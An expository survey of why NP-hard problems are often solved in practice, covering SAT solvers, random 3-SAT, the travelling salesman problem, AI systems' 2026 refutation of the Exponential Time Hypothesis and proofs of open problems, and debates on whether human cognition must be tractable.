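Their central result is that the logarithm of the speed-up equals the information that the training data and the solution share, measured as the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. Eighty shared bits make the search 2⁸⁰ times as fast. They acknowledge that this follows by simple algebra once they define search time as T/p. The result explains what training has to achieve, but not how to achieve it or how close present models come.

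They also found a limit on how much training can help. If a single process generates both the training data and the new tasks, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that process. Learning therefore helps most in a complicated world. Solomonoff's own weighting of programs takes only a few lines to define, so if tasks arose at random according to those weights, solutions to past tasks would almost never help much with new ones.

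Human writing seems to be far richer. Under Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next grows roughly as their length to the power 0.8. If this continues indefinitely, there is no fixed ceiling on what a model can learn from text. Achille and Soatto calculate that solutions 10,000 tokens (word fragments) long would require about 100,000 tokens of training data, though they call this a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch.

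Their theory covers only tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, such as writing programs that can be tested or proofs that a proof checker can verify. On such tasks, a model with unlimited computing power could succeed by brute force without having learned anything. They compare such a model to a savant. They argue that researchers should measure a model's success per unit of time or computation, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model has learned to search efficiently.

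Work in 2026 has addressed both parts of the problem, learning and search. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses Solomonoff's weighting to explain how a learner can succeed on cases it has not seen. One version lets programs draw on a fixed body of outside data, but the paper does not account for the time and memory that programs need.

*The program is still there* (2026) concerns the minimum time needed to search for a program. Levin's and Hutter's theorems give only upper bounds on the running time of their own algorithms, so they don't rule out a much faster search. The paper cites one lower bound that requires no unproved assumption, Brandt's 2024 proof that no algorithm can decide whether a string's value on Levin's measure is below a given limit in time proportional to the string's length. The known methods take exponential time, but nobody has proved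 that exponential time is necessary.

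## Why are problems that are hard in theory so often solved in practice?

Companies solve NP-hard problems every day. Before a new processor is manufactured, engineers check whether its circuits can ever give a wrong answer by turning the question into a SAT problem. These problems can have more than a million variables, and a program often solves them within hours. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which implies only that, unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some inputs. Engineers may never encounter those inputs when they check a chip.

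### How a SAT solver learns from conflicts

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what the constraints then force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it and adds a constraint that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

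Suppose the robot with seven constraints also has twenty optional sensors that don't affect the other parts, and the solver happens to guess about the sensors first.

| Step | What the solver does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guesses a setting for each of the 20 sensors | None |
| 2 | Guesses that there is no second battery | None |
| 3 | Adds the tether | The robot needs a second battery or a tether |
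| 4 | Adds the camera | A tether requires a camera |
| 5 | Reaches a contradiction | A camera requires a second battery |
| 6 | Learns "the robot has a second battery" | This follows from the constraints in steps 3 to 5 |
| 7 | Drops every guess and adds the second battery | The learned constraint |
| 8 | Rules out the arm, the sonar and the camera | Each clashes with the second battery |
| 9 | Reports that no robot works | The robot needs an arm, a camera or a sonar |

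In step 6 the solver works backwards from the contradiction and combines the constraints that led to it. The contradiction does not depend on the sensors, so the solver can drop its guesses about them too.

A program that guessed in the same order but learned nothing would go back and change its latest sensor guess, then reach the same two contradictions. It could repeat this for all 2²⁰ sensor settings and reach about two million contradictions, whereas CDCL reaches two.

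On real problems, a learned constraint usually involves several variables, and a solver may learn millions of these constraints. It discards the ones it rarely uses, often restarts its search while keeping the rest, and gives priority to guessing the values of variables involved in recent contradictions. Good engineering also helps. Chaff, a solver presented by Princeton researchers in 2001, was ten to a hundred times as fast as its rivals on difficult problems.

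In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle an old question about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits, yet 800 processors solved the problem in about two days and produced a proof of 200 terabytes.

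The same kind of solver can fail on a problem with 380 variables, such as whether 20 pigeons can fit into 19 holes, one to a hole. A person can see by counting that this is impossible, but CDCL works by combining constraints two at a time. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any proof of this kind grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, whether or not P equals NP.

Nobody has fully explained why industrial problems are so much easier than this. One partial answer is that they often contain a "backdoor", a small set of variables whose values make everything else easy to work out. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman reported in 2003 that a logistics problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of only 12. Twelve variables have 4,096 settings, which a computer can try in an instant. But there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, so the solver also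 needs a good heuristic for finding the right ones.

### Random problems and the peak at 4.27

In the early 1990s several groups looked for hard problems by generating problems at random. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque did this for 3-SAT in 1992. For each constraint, their program picked three variables and decided by coin toss whether each appeared as "true" or "false". They then counted the steps a backtracking solver needed.

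The difficulty depended mainly on the number of constraints per variable. With few constraints, most lists have many solutions and the solver soon finds one, while with many constraints it runs into contradictions after a few guesses. The hardest lists were in between, at about 4.3 constraints per variable, where roughly half the lists have a solution. Later calculations put the boundary between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable lists at about 4.27 for very long lists.

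A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the boundary. Any assignment satisfies a random constraint with probability 7/8, so n variables and m constraints have on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. This average falls below 1 at 5.19 constraints per variable, so almost all long lists beyond that point are inconsistent. The true boundary is lower because solutions come in clusters. With 100 variables and 427 constraints, the average is about 220,000 solutions, even though around half the lists have none.

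Random problems near the boundary are much harder for CDCL than industrial ones, and it can fail on those with only several hundred variables. Finding a solution is sometimes far easier than showing that there is none. In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method from statistical physics that can solve random lists with a million variables at 4.2 constraints per variable, but it can't prove a list inconsistent. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that, for almost all random lists well above the boundary, any proof of inconsistency of the kind CDCL produces must be exponentially long. A reasoner with a large, unstructured set of assumptions could therefore have great trouble proving that they conflict.

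### A tour of 85,900 cities

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The largest famous example that researchers have solved exactly has 85,900 "cities", which were points a laser had to visit on a computer chip. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. Keld Helsgaun found the best tour with a heuristic in 2004, and in 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and their colleagues proved that no tour is shorter. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

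Their program starts with an easier problem, in which each city must have two links, but the links don't have to form a single tour and can be fractional. The shortest solution to this problem can't be longer than the shortest tour, so it gives a lower limit. If the cities form two distant groups of three, for example, the shortest solution is two separate triangles. Every real tour must have at least two links between the groups, so the program adds that constraint and solves the problem again. Each such constraint can raise the lower limit. When the program finds no more useful constraints, it splits the problem into cases, and it stops once the lower limit reaches the length of the best known tour.

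This method also has bad cases. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed a 200-city problem that took the same program several days, more than a million times as long as ordinary problems of that size. Size is thus a poor guide to difficulty, and even the record of solving a problem with 85,900 cities doesn't guarantee that the next 200-city problem can be solved quickly.

### Averages and noise

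Theorists have tried to explain such successes by measuring the average running time instead of the worst. Herbert Wilf showed in 1984 that a simple backtracking program can decide whether three colours are enough to give linked points in a network different colours, and that it takes fewer than 200 steps on average, however large the network is. His average counts all networks of a given size equally, which is the same as deciding each possible link by a coin toss. Any four points are then all linked to one another with probability 1/64, and four such points need four colours, so the program almost always finds such a group early and can stop. Maps of countries are very different from these random networks, so Wilf's result doesn't help with them.

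An algorithm's average running time depends on which inputs are likely. One natural choice is Solomonoff's weighting, which gives more weight to inputs that a short program can produce. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that under this weighting, the average running time of any algorithm is as bad as its worst case, apart from a constant factor. This is because a short program can find the algorithm's slowest input of a given size by trying every input of that size, so the slowest input gets a large weight.

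Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, needs weaker assumptions about the inputs. An adversary picks the worst input it can, random noise then changes every number slightly, and the theorist calculates the average running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng wanted to explain why the simplex method is almost always fast in practice. Companies have used this method since the 1940s to plan production and transport. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the method moves from corner to corner towards the best one. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a squashed n-dimensional cube on which the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. Spielman and Teng proved that a little noise makes the expected number of steps polynomial, because the solids that slow the method down depend on very precise numbers.

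Noise helps with some NP-hard problems too. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that it makes the knapsack problem tractable on average. Their results imply that noise doesn't do the same for the travelling salesman problem unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Something else must explain how the 85,900-city tour was solved, probably the structure of real layouts.

### Learning to reason

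A reasoner can also benefit from experience of the world it reasons about. In *Learning to Reason*, first published in 1994, Roni Khardon and Dan Roth questioned the usual division of labour, where one program writes down what is known and another derives conclusions from it. Deriving conclusions is coNP-hard for ordinary propositional knowledge. They let the reasoner study examples first and judged it only by whether it then answered questions about that world correctly.

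Suppose a workshop builds robots from 100 optional parts, following rules that a new engineer doesn't know. The engineer wants to find out which statements of the form "every robot has an arm, a camera or no tether" are true. There are about 1.3 million such statements with three parts each. The engineer looks at 1,868 robots chosen at random and accepts every statement that holds for all of them. A statement that fails for at least 1 per cent of robots passes this test with probability at most 0.99¹⁸⁶⁸, or about 7 in a billion. Across all 1.3 million statements, the chance that at least one such statement passes is below 1 per cent.

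Checking a statement against 1,868 examples takes almost no time, whereas deriving it from a written list of rules could take exponential time. The engineer can take this shortcut because every finished robot is a solution to the workshop's SAT problem that the engineer didn't have to compute. However, the engineer may accept a rule that fails for one robot in a thousand, and the guarantee no longer holds if the workshop starts to build different robots. The ideal procedure allows neither kind of error, but many practical reasoners could accept both.

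Khardon and Roth also found that, for some kinds of rules and questions, a reasoner using a small, well-chosen set of examples always answers correctly, even though reasoning from the usual written form of the same rules is intractable.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of these successes improved the worst case. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how far it could improve, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists with n variables, for some constant c above 0.

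Researchers had been lowering c for decades. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. The problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* lists 1.307ⁿ as the record for a randomised algorithm as of August 2026. For 100 variables, the differences are already large on the machine that performs a billion steps per second, ignoring smaller factors in the running times.

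| Method | Value of c | Steps for 100 variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1985 algorithm | 0.69 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 25,000 years |
| Record in August 2026 | 0.39 | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 7 minutes |

ETH allowed further progress of this kind, but only down to some floor above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had proved there is no floor. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives OpenAI's bound as 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for every positive c the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn). The algorithm also counts the solutions, and it works for constraints of any fixed length. It therefore also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH),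 which says that no single improvement on 2ⁿ, however small, works for constraints of every fixed length.

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI asked the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and check its own proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refuted. They worked without pay. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Both companies' results have proofs in Lean.

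Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They wrote that the main ideas were their own, but that ChatGPT had been invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches.

Roughly speaking, Anthropic's algorithm divides the problem among K groups. Every two groups share some true-or-false values, and each group has a table that covers all the values it shares with the others. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible shared values, where each term is the product of one entry from every table. The algorithm rewrites this sum as a combination of sums that take less computation, adding some and subtracting others, then merges groups and repeats.

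Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that each level of the construction squares the number of groups and multiplies the exponent by a constant factor, 1/√2 in the version he uses, so two levels halve the exponent. If the construction starts with two groups, ten levels reduce the exponent to 1/32 of its original size but produce 2¹⁰²⁴ groups. In general, K groups reduce the exponent by a factor of √(log₂ K), which is why the bound contains a square root.

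### Why the new algorithm doesn't help in practice

The fraction in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. The values below use logarithms to base 2 and generously set the hidden constant to 1.

| Variables (n) | log n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.97 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 0.66 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 560 | 0.386 |

With a million variables, the formula gives 2^(967,000) steps instead of 2^(1,000,000). It does not match the older record, where c is 0.386, until n reaches about 2⁵⁶⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2²⁶⁶).

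The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. His improvements lower this to about 2^(8.6 billion), a number with 2.6 billion digits. He also proved a limit on what adjusting the constants can achieve. In a model that counts only the main part of the running time, no algorithm in a class that includes all known constructions of this type can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

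OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of its two versions tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow responds to the hope that some version might help solve SAT problems in practice by predicting that it "will never beat" CDCL.

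### Which hardness results lost their support

The refutation matters more for theory, because hundreds of results had the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least this much time". Those results no longer prove their lower bounds, although Fortnow points out that the bounds may still be true. Some of the bounds are now known to be false.

| Earlier conclusion | What it assumed | Position now |
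|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest group of mutual strangers among n people takes exponential time | ETH | False |
| Regrouping a network with k changes takes time exponential in k | ETH | False |
| For a group of k mutual friends, trying every group is essentially optimal | ETH | No longer supported |
| Finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list takes about n² steps | SETH | No longer supported |

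The first row follows because fast translations into 3-SAT exist that hardly increase the number of variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems with such translations, but notes that the method doesn't obviously extend to problems whose solution must form a connected network. A natural way to express connection is to record a neighbour for each point, which takes about log n true-or-false variables per point, or n log n in total. The new algorithm's saving is too small to make up for the extra factor of log n.

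The second row concerns Cluster Editing, the problem of adding or removing as few links as possible so that a network splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) needed a new translation into 3-SAT to show that the problem benefits. Other assumptions proved false in the same weeks for separate reasons. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) mentions the conjecture that deciding whether three numbers in a list of n sum to zero takes about n² steps.

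P versus NP is still open, since the new running time is far above any polynomial. The best known algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps for subset sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, and about 2ⁿ steps for the travelling salesman problem with n cities. Translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. A simple translation of a tour uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, so 100 cities need 10,000 variables. Even if the new algorithm reduced the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables, it would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the existing method. Fortnow calculates that faster algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

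Many of the lost results have close replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. For 3-SAT, this means that no algorithm takes only 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The October algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent, n log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds n^c for every such c. If the hypothesis is true, 3-SAT with a million variables might take 2^(871,000) steps (c = 0.99) instead of 2^(1,000,000), which is still far too many to run.

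Brunner and colleagues showed how to convert old results systematically. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through every point of a flat network takes at least about 2^(√n) steps, and the older hypothesis gives almost the same limit, with n^0.49 in place of √n. But confidence in any such hypothesis has fallen. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) remarks that theorists disagree about whether this one is reasonable, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if it fails.

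### Finding proofs

Proof search has the same gap between theory and practice. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-complete, yet AI systems found proofs of many famous conjectures in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, in an effort that began a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians have overshadowed the result.

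OpenAI's release of 6 October was broader. Fortnow counted 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, and added that the system solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given (Computational Complexity), so it must have attempted more than 3,700.

These proofs can't have come from blind search. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of a thousand tokens to choose from, and the Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm wrote only 14 million tokens in total. What it had learned from earlier mathematics must have led it to a tiny, unusually promising part of that space, much as a learned constraint keeps a SAT solver away from dead ends. Achille and Soatto's analysis of learned search predicts this kind of speedup.

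Checking also matters, because a system can make many bad attempts as long as something reliably rejects them. When one of its models disproved a conjecture in geometry, OpenAI noted that mathematics is a clear test of reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Scientific American describes a successful prompt that told the model to divide its work among as many as 64 agents, and says that communication among agents is a known way to reduce false proofs.

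The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested to the magazine that some of these problems were never very hard. Once a problem has a reputation for difficulty, experts and students may spend less time on it, so an easy solution can go unnoticed for years. This fits the theory well, because NP-completeness implies that some provable statements are hard to find proofs for (if P differs from NP), but not that the famous ones are among them. People also tend to pose conjectures that connect with mathematics they already know, and these probably have more usable structure than random statements.

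It is unclear why the other 90 per cent of the problems remained unsolved. Some may have no proof of manageable length, and others may have short proofs that the system missed. Even a very good mathematician would probably solve only a small share of these open problems, since people had already tried and failed to solve them.

### Fortnow's Optiland

In 2022 Fortnow used the name "Optiland" for a world with most of the benefits of P = NP but without its main drawback, the loss of secure encryption. He argued that machine learning was leading there. He also dreamed of an AI that could fill in the details of the informal proofs in one of his papers and verify them, but thought this was a long way off. By November 2026 he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years (Computational Complexity).

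In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, including P versus NP. Fortnow recalls a joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven million, because a fast algorithm could then find the other six proofs. AI has started to find these proofs without such an algorithm, beginning with the Navier–Stokes problem. Fortnow now says that people are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP, and asks what it would let them do, besides breaking codes, that they can't do by other means.

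He believes P versus NP, one of many mathematical problems AI has left unsolved, will need new techniques that AI won't find on its own. His forecasting record gives some reason to doubt this, and he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

A proof that P = NP that gave a fast enough algorithm would also provide guarantees, which AI does not. A planner could be certain that no cheaper schedule exists, and a mathematician could learn that a conjecture has no proof shorter than a billion symbols. When an AI system fails to find a cheaper schedule or a proof, one may still exist. Similarly, if an AI system finds a contradiction in a set of assumptions, a proof checker can confirm it, but if it finds none, the assumptions may still be inconsistent.

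## Must human thinking be tractable?

Nobody requires SAT solvers or AI systems to succeed on every input, so they can fail on some NP-hard problems and still be useful. Some theories of human thinking, however, describe people as computing functions that no known method can compute in a realistic time. A psychologist may propose, for example, that people choose the best possible combination of options or accept the most coherent set of beliefs. Some cognitive scientists argue that any such theory must be wrong, because a brain has limited time and memory.

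### The argument from limited resources

The argument concerns what a mind computes, not how. The neuroscientist David Marr illustrated this distinction with a cash register, which computes addition whether it uses decimal or binary numbers and whatever it is made of. A theory of a mental capacity similarly pairs each possible input, such as a list of options, with an output, such as a choice. If no method can produce those outputs in a realistic time, people can't be producing them either.

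This conclusion assumes that a brain is not exponentially faster than an ordinary computer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this assumption as safe, though unproven. The only likely exception is quantum computing, but the brain is probably too large and too warm for quantum effects to matter to its thinking.

In 2001 the philosopher Marcello Frixione argued that human mental capacities must be computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, called this the P-Cognition thesis and described three ways researchers had reacted to theories that failed this test. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater rejected logic as a model of everyday reasoning because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. Hector Levesque kept logic but wanted to adjust it until people could realistically use it. Others kept their intractable theories and assumed that people use heuristics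 to apply them. Van Rooij considers only Levesque's reaction sensible. Oaksford and Chater preferred Bayesian inference, but it is also intractable, so intractability is not a reason to choose it over logic.

In *Cognition and Intractability*, van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues use pizza to show how a theory can be adjusted. With 30 toppings, a customer can order over a billion different pizzas. A brain that compared 100 pizzas per second would need four months to find the best one, and with 40 toppings it would need three and a half centuries. If the value of a pizza were the sum of the values of its toppings, the customer could consider each topping once and accept all the ones they like. But toppings can clash. A theory that includes interactions between pairs of toppings is more realistic, but it makes the problem NP-hard. Requiring tractability can therefore rule out a theory, but a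 tractable theory may still be false.

### When one number is small

Van Rooij thought that polynomial time was too strict a standard, because some NP-hard problems are easy whenever one feature of the input is small. One example is dropping as few assumptions as possible to resolve every conflict, when each conflict is between two assumptions.

Suppose a reasoner has n assumptions, knows which pairs conflict, and wants to find out whether it can remove every conflict by dropping at most k assumptions. It picks any conflicting pair, A and B. At least one must be dropped, so it explores two cases, one without A and one without B. In each case it picks a remaining conflict and splits again. No case may drop more than k assumptions, so the search ends after at most k rounds of splitting, with at most 2ᵏ cases, and takes roughly 2ᵏ × n steps.

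The table compares this search with two cruder ones for k = 10. It uses van Rooij's illustrative speed of 10,000 steps per second and counts one step for each selection or group.

| Assumptions (n) | Trying every selection | Trying every group of ten | Splitting on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,600 years | 12 days | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁸ years | 55 years | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁸⁹ years | 830 billion years | 1.7 minutes |

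The search time depends mostly on how many assumptions are at fault, and only slightly on the total number. With k = 20, searching 100 assumptions takes nearly three hours.

The reasoner can also shrink the problem before it starts to search. If an assumption conflicts with more than ten others, the reasoner must drop it, because keeping it would mean dropping all of those. Each remaining assumption has at most ten conflicts, so dropping ten of them can remove at most 100 conflicts. If more than 100 remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, the remaining problem is small, however many assumptions the reasoner began with.

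A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in a time equal to a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that depends only on the parameter, here k. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that every such problem can be shrunk to a size that depends only on the parameter. They see a parallel in experiments where people turn a complicated problem into a simpler one with the same solution before solving it. They also propose that AI models of mental capacities should be fixed-parameter tractable.

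Van Rooij proposed that human mental capacities must be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. She called this the FPT-Cognition thesis and developed it further in a 2008 article, "The Tractable Cognition Thesis". The FPT-Cognition thesis permits every theory that the P-Cognition thesis permits, and some others.

It still excludes many theories, because a small parameter doesn't always help. Suppose a manager wants to choose k employees so that everyone else has worked with at least one of them. Nobody knows a method much better than trying every group of k. This problem is W[1]-hard, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable in k unless two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are the same. Most theorists believe they differ, just as they believe P differs from NP.

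Van Rooij applied the standard to a theory by the philosopher Paul Thagard, in which people accept some beliefs and reject others to make the whole as coherent as possible. Some pairs of beliefs support each other and should be accepted or rejected together, while other pairs compete, so that accepting one belief counts against accepting the other. Finding the most coherent division is NP-hard, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of competing pairs. Ten such pairs involve at most 20 beliefs, which a reasoner can accept or reject in about a million ways. For each of these ways, a fast method finds the best division of the remaining beliefs. Thagard's theory could therefore be realistic if people's beliefs contain few competing pairs, but only observation can show whether they do. Van Rooij accepts that her thesis doesn't define "small" exactly and that psychologists have to supply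 the numbers.

### Objections and replies

A theory about growth without limit can still matter for finite brains with finite problems, because a finite input can be far too large, as the 30 toppings were. Van Rooij accepts that intractability does not matter when the whole input is small, and her thesis allows for this because input size can itself be the parameter. Extra hardware helps very little. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could compare pizzas as fast as the whole brain did in the example, the customer could handle only about 36 more toppings in the same time. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, add that nobody knows where to set a limit on the inputs people can handle. Linguists face the same difficulty, and they allow sentences of any length although every actual sentence ends.

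These replies explain why growth is worth studying, but showing that a particular theory fails at the sizes people actually face still requires a calculation like the one for the pizzas.

If the worst cases never arise, van Rooij argues, the theory covers the wrong set of inputs, and the psychologist should restate it for the inputs that do occur. The restated problem will have its own worst case, which has to be tractable. She adds that analyzing the average case often leads to the same conclusion. Someone looking for one particular selection among 2ⁿ has to examine half of them on average, which is still an exponential number.

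That example covers only blind search, and nobody may know how to restate the theory. Industrial SAT problems are easier than the worst case, yet researchers have not worked out exactly which problems are easy. People could likewise be computing an NP-hard function on all the inputs they meet, even though no psychologist can say what those inputs have in common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that little is known about how often hard cases arise in ordinary life.

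Many psychologists would say instead that people use heuristics. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people choose the best pizza by considering one topping at a time. Van Rooij replies that such people compute whatever the heuristic produces, which is not always the best pizza, so the theory misdescribes them. If an approximate answer is good enough, the theory should specify how close it has to be, and finding an answer that close must be tractable. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, call it "dysfunctional" to explain how people compute an intractable function by pointing to a heuristic.

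This reply is convincing when a theory is meant to predict people's choices, but less so when it is meant to identify their aims. No chess player computes perfect play, yet the aim of winning explains why players adopt one heuristic and abandon another. Van Rooij accepts that a standard of good reasoning need not be tractable, but doubts that it makes sense to judge people by a standard that no physical system could meet.

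People also do many things effortlessly that theorists describe with intractable functions. Van Rooij concludes that the theorists have described the task wrongly or chosen the wrong standard of tractability. Szymanik and Verbrugge report a case that offers some evidence against this view. In 2016 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues compared logical languages in which people might represent concepts such as "red or not square". People's responses fitted languages in which consistency is hard to check better than they fitted Horn clauses, for which it is easy. But experiments like this usually involve only a few features, so the number of features is the small parameter. With three yes-or-no features, there are just eight cases to check.

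Random guessing doesn't make such problems tractable either. The "nondeterministic" machines used to define NP always make the right guess if there is one, but a brain that guesses at random has only a one-in-a-billion chance of picking the single best pizza out of a billion.

### Who chooses the heuristics?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues avoid the objection about heuristics by leaving out the intractable function. In their view, people have an "adaptive toolbox" of quick rules that work well in the right surroundings. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can bet on that one and will usually be right. Each rule is easy to apply, but people also need to have a good set of rules and know when to use each one.

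Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, studied how hard it is to find such a set. In their model, an environment is a list of situations, each with the events that are present and the actions that would be good enough. A heuristic checks for certain events in a fixed order and takes the action attached to the first one it finds, or a default action if it finds none. A toolbox is a set of heuristics with a similar rule for choosing among them, and its score is the share of situations in which it selects a good enough action.

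With ten events and ten actions there are 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes, and with 40 events there are more toolboxes than particles in the universe. A large number of possibilities doesn't prove that a search is hard, but Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* that finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a required score is NP-hard for any required score above zero.

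Rich and colleagues showed that the problem remains NP-hard even when a good toolbox is certain to exist, and even when the toolbox contains a single heuristic. It can also be hard when there are only two actions and exactly one is good enough in each situation. In that case, always taking whichever action is right more often succeeds at least half the time, so only scores above one half can be hard to reach.

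A slowly changing environment, where the toolbox only has to keep up, doesn't help either. If a toolbox could be repaired quickly after each small change, one could start from an almost empty environment and add one event, action or situation at a time, repairing the toolbox after each step, until the environment was complete. This would solve the original problem quickly, so if P differs from NP, some repairs must be hard. A small change in the environment can require a completely different toolbox, and a process that makes only small improvements may never find it.

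Rich and colleagues compare the explanation that evolution was lucky to explaining a hundred tails in a row as chance tosses of a fair coin. It could have happened, but anyone who saw it would look for something unusual about the coin. The comparison is only partly fair, because their theorems rule out a fast process that finds a good toolbox in every environment where one exists, while human ancestors had to adapt only to the environments they lived in, which may have been easy ones. Rich and colleagues accept this, and ask toolbox theorists to find out which features of an environment make a good toolbox easy to find. The same demand applies to the rival Bayesian theories.

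Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) later extended the argument in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* to the proposals that the mind consists of many specialised modules and that it makes the best use of limited resources. They concluded that both proposals, like the adaptive toolbox, move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution without solving it.

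### People on hard puzzles

Psychologists have also tested how well people cope with NP-hard problems. In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave people travelling salesman puzzles with 10 or 20 points. Both of their experiments supported their hypothesis that the difficulty depends less on the total number of points than on how many lie inside the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all of them. People's tours were close to the best known ones, much better than those produced by three well-known heuristics, and on average better than 99.9 per cent of random tours.

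Ten years later, Vladimir Deineko and colleagues proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of points inside the boundary. Szymanik and Verbrugge explain that when every point lies on a circle, the shortest tour goes round it, and each point inside makes the problem harder. The exponential growth can therefore be confined to the same feature that made the puzzles difficult for people. We would expect this kind of match if van Rooij's thesis were true, but a single match is not strong evidence for it.

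Matthew Dry and colleagues (2006) found that the time people took to solve traveling salesman puzzles with 10 to 120 points grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. No method that fast can always find the shortest tour unless P equals NP, so these people must have been doing something easier, such as finding a good tour. That task is tractable, since Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the late 1990s that for points on a flat surface, a polynomial-time method can find a tour whose length is within any chosen percentage of the shortest.

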